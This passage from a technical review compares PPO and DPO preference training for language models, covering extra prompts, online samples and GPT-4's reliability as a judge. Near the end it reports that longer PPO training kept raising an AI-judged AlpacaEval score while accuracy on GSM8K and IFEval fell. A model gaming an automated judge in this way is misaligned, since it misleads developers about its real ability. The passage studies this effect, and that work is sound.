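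**Extra prompts** do not explain PPO's lead in the main comparison by Ivison and colleagues, because PPO used only prompts from the preference dataset. When they replaced some of the UltraFeedback prompts with unlabeled ones about mathematics and code, PPO's average score fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with all four reward models. Prompts aimed at a single task did help. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set, PPO raised accuracy on GSM8K from 46% to 62%. Standard DPO cannot train on unlabeled prompts. In the summarization experiment of Rafailov and colleagues, DPO beat PPO even though PPO had extra Reddit prompts.

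**New samples** are harder to rule out as a cause of the gap, because PPO generates them during training. Ivison and colleagues matched the labeled data but not the generated responses, and they did not test an online version of DPO. Xu and colleagues did test iterative DPO, which closed most of the reward gap on HH-RLHF. Neither study shows that the gap between PPO and offline DPO comes from the reinforcement learning objective alone.

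A small difference on summarization or dialogue could come from the AI judge, since changing the question to GPT-4 reversed the order of DPO and PPO on TL;DR. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 agreed with people on only 60% of the comparisons between PPO and DPO. In both studies, human raters checking the main result favored the same method that GPT-4 did in the main evaluation.

The problem is smaller in Ivison and colleagues' study, because most of their benchmarks have correct answers or automatic checks. PPO led by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model is the judge, compared with 0.7 points on the whole set. They also found that longer PPO training kept raising the AlpacaEval score while accuracy fell on GSM8K and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, a decline that AlpacaEval alone would not have shown.
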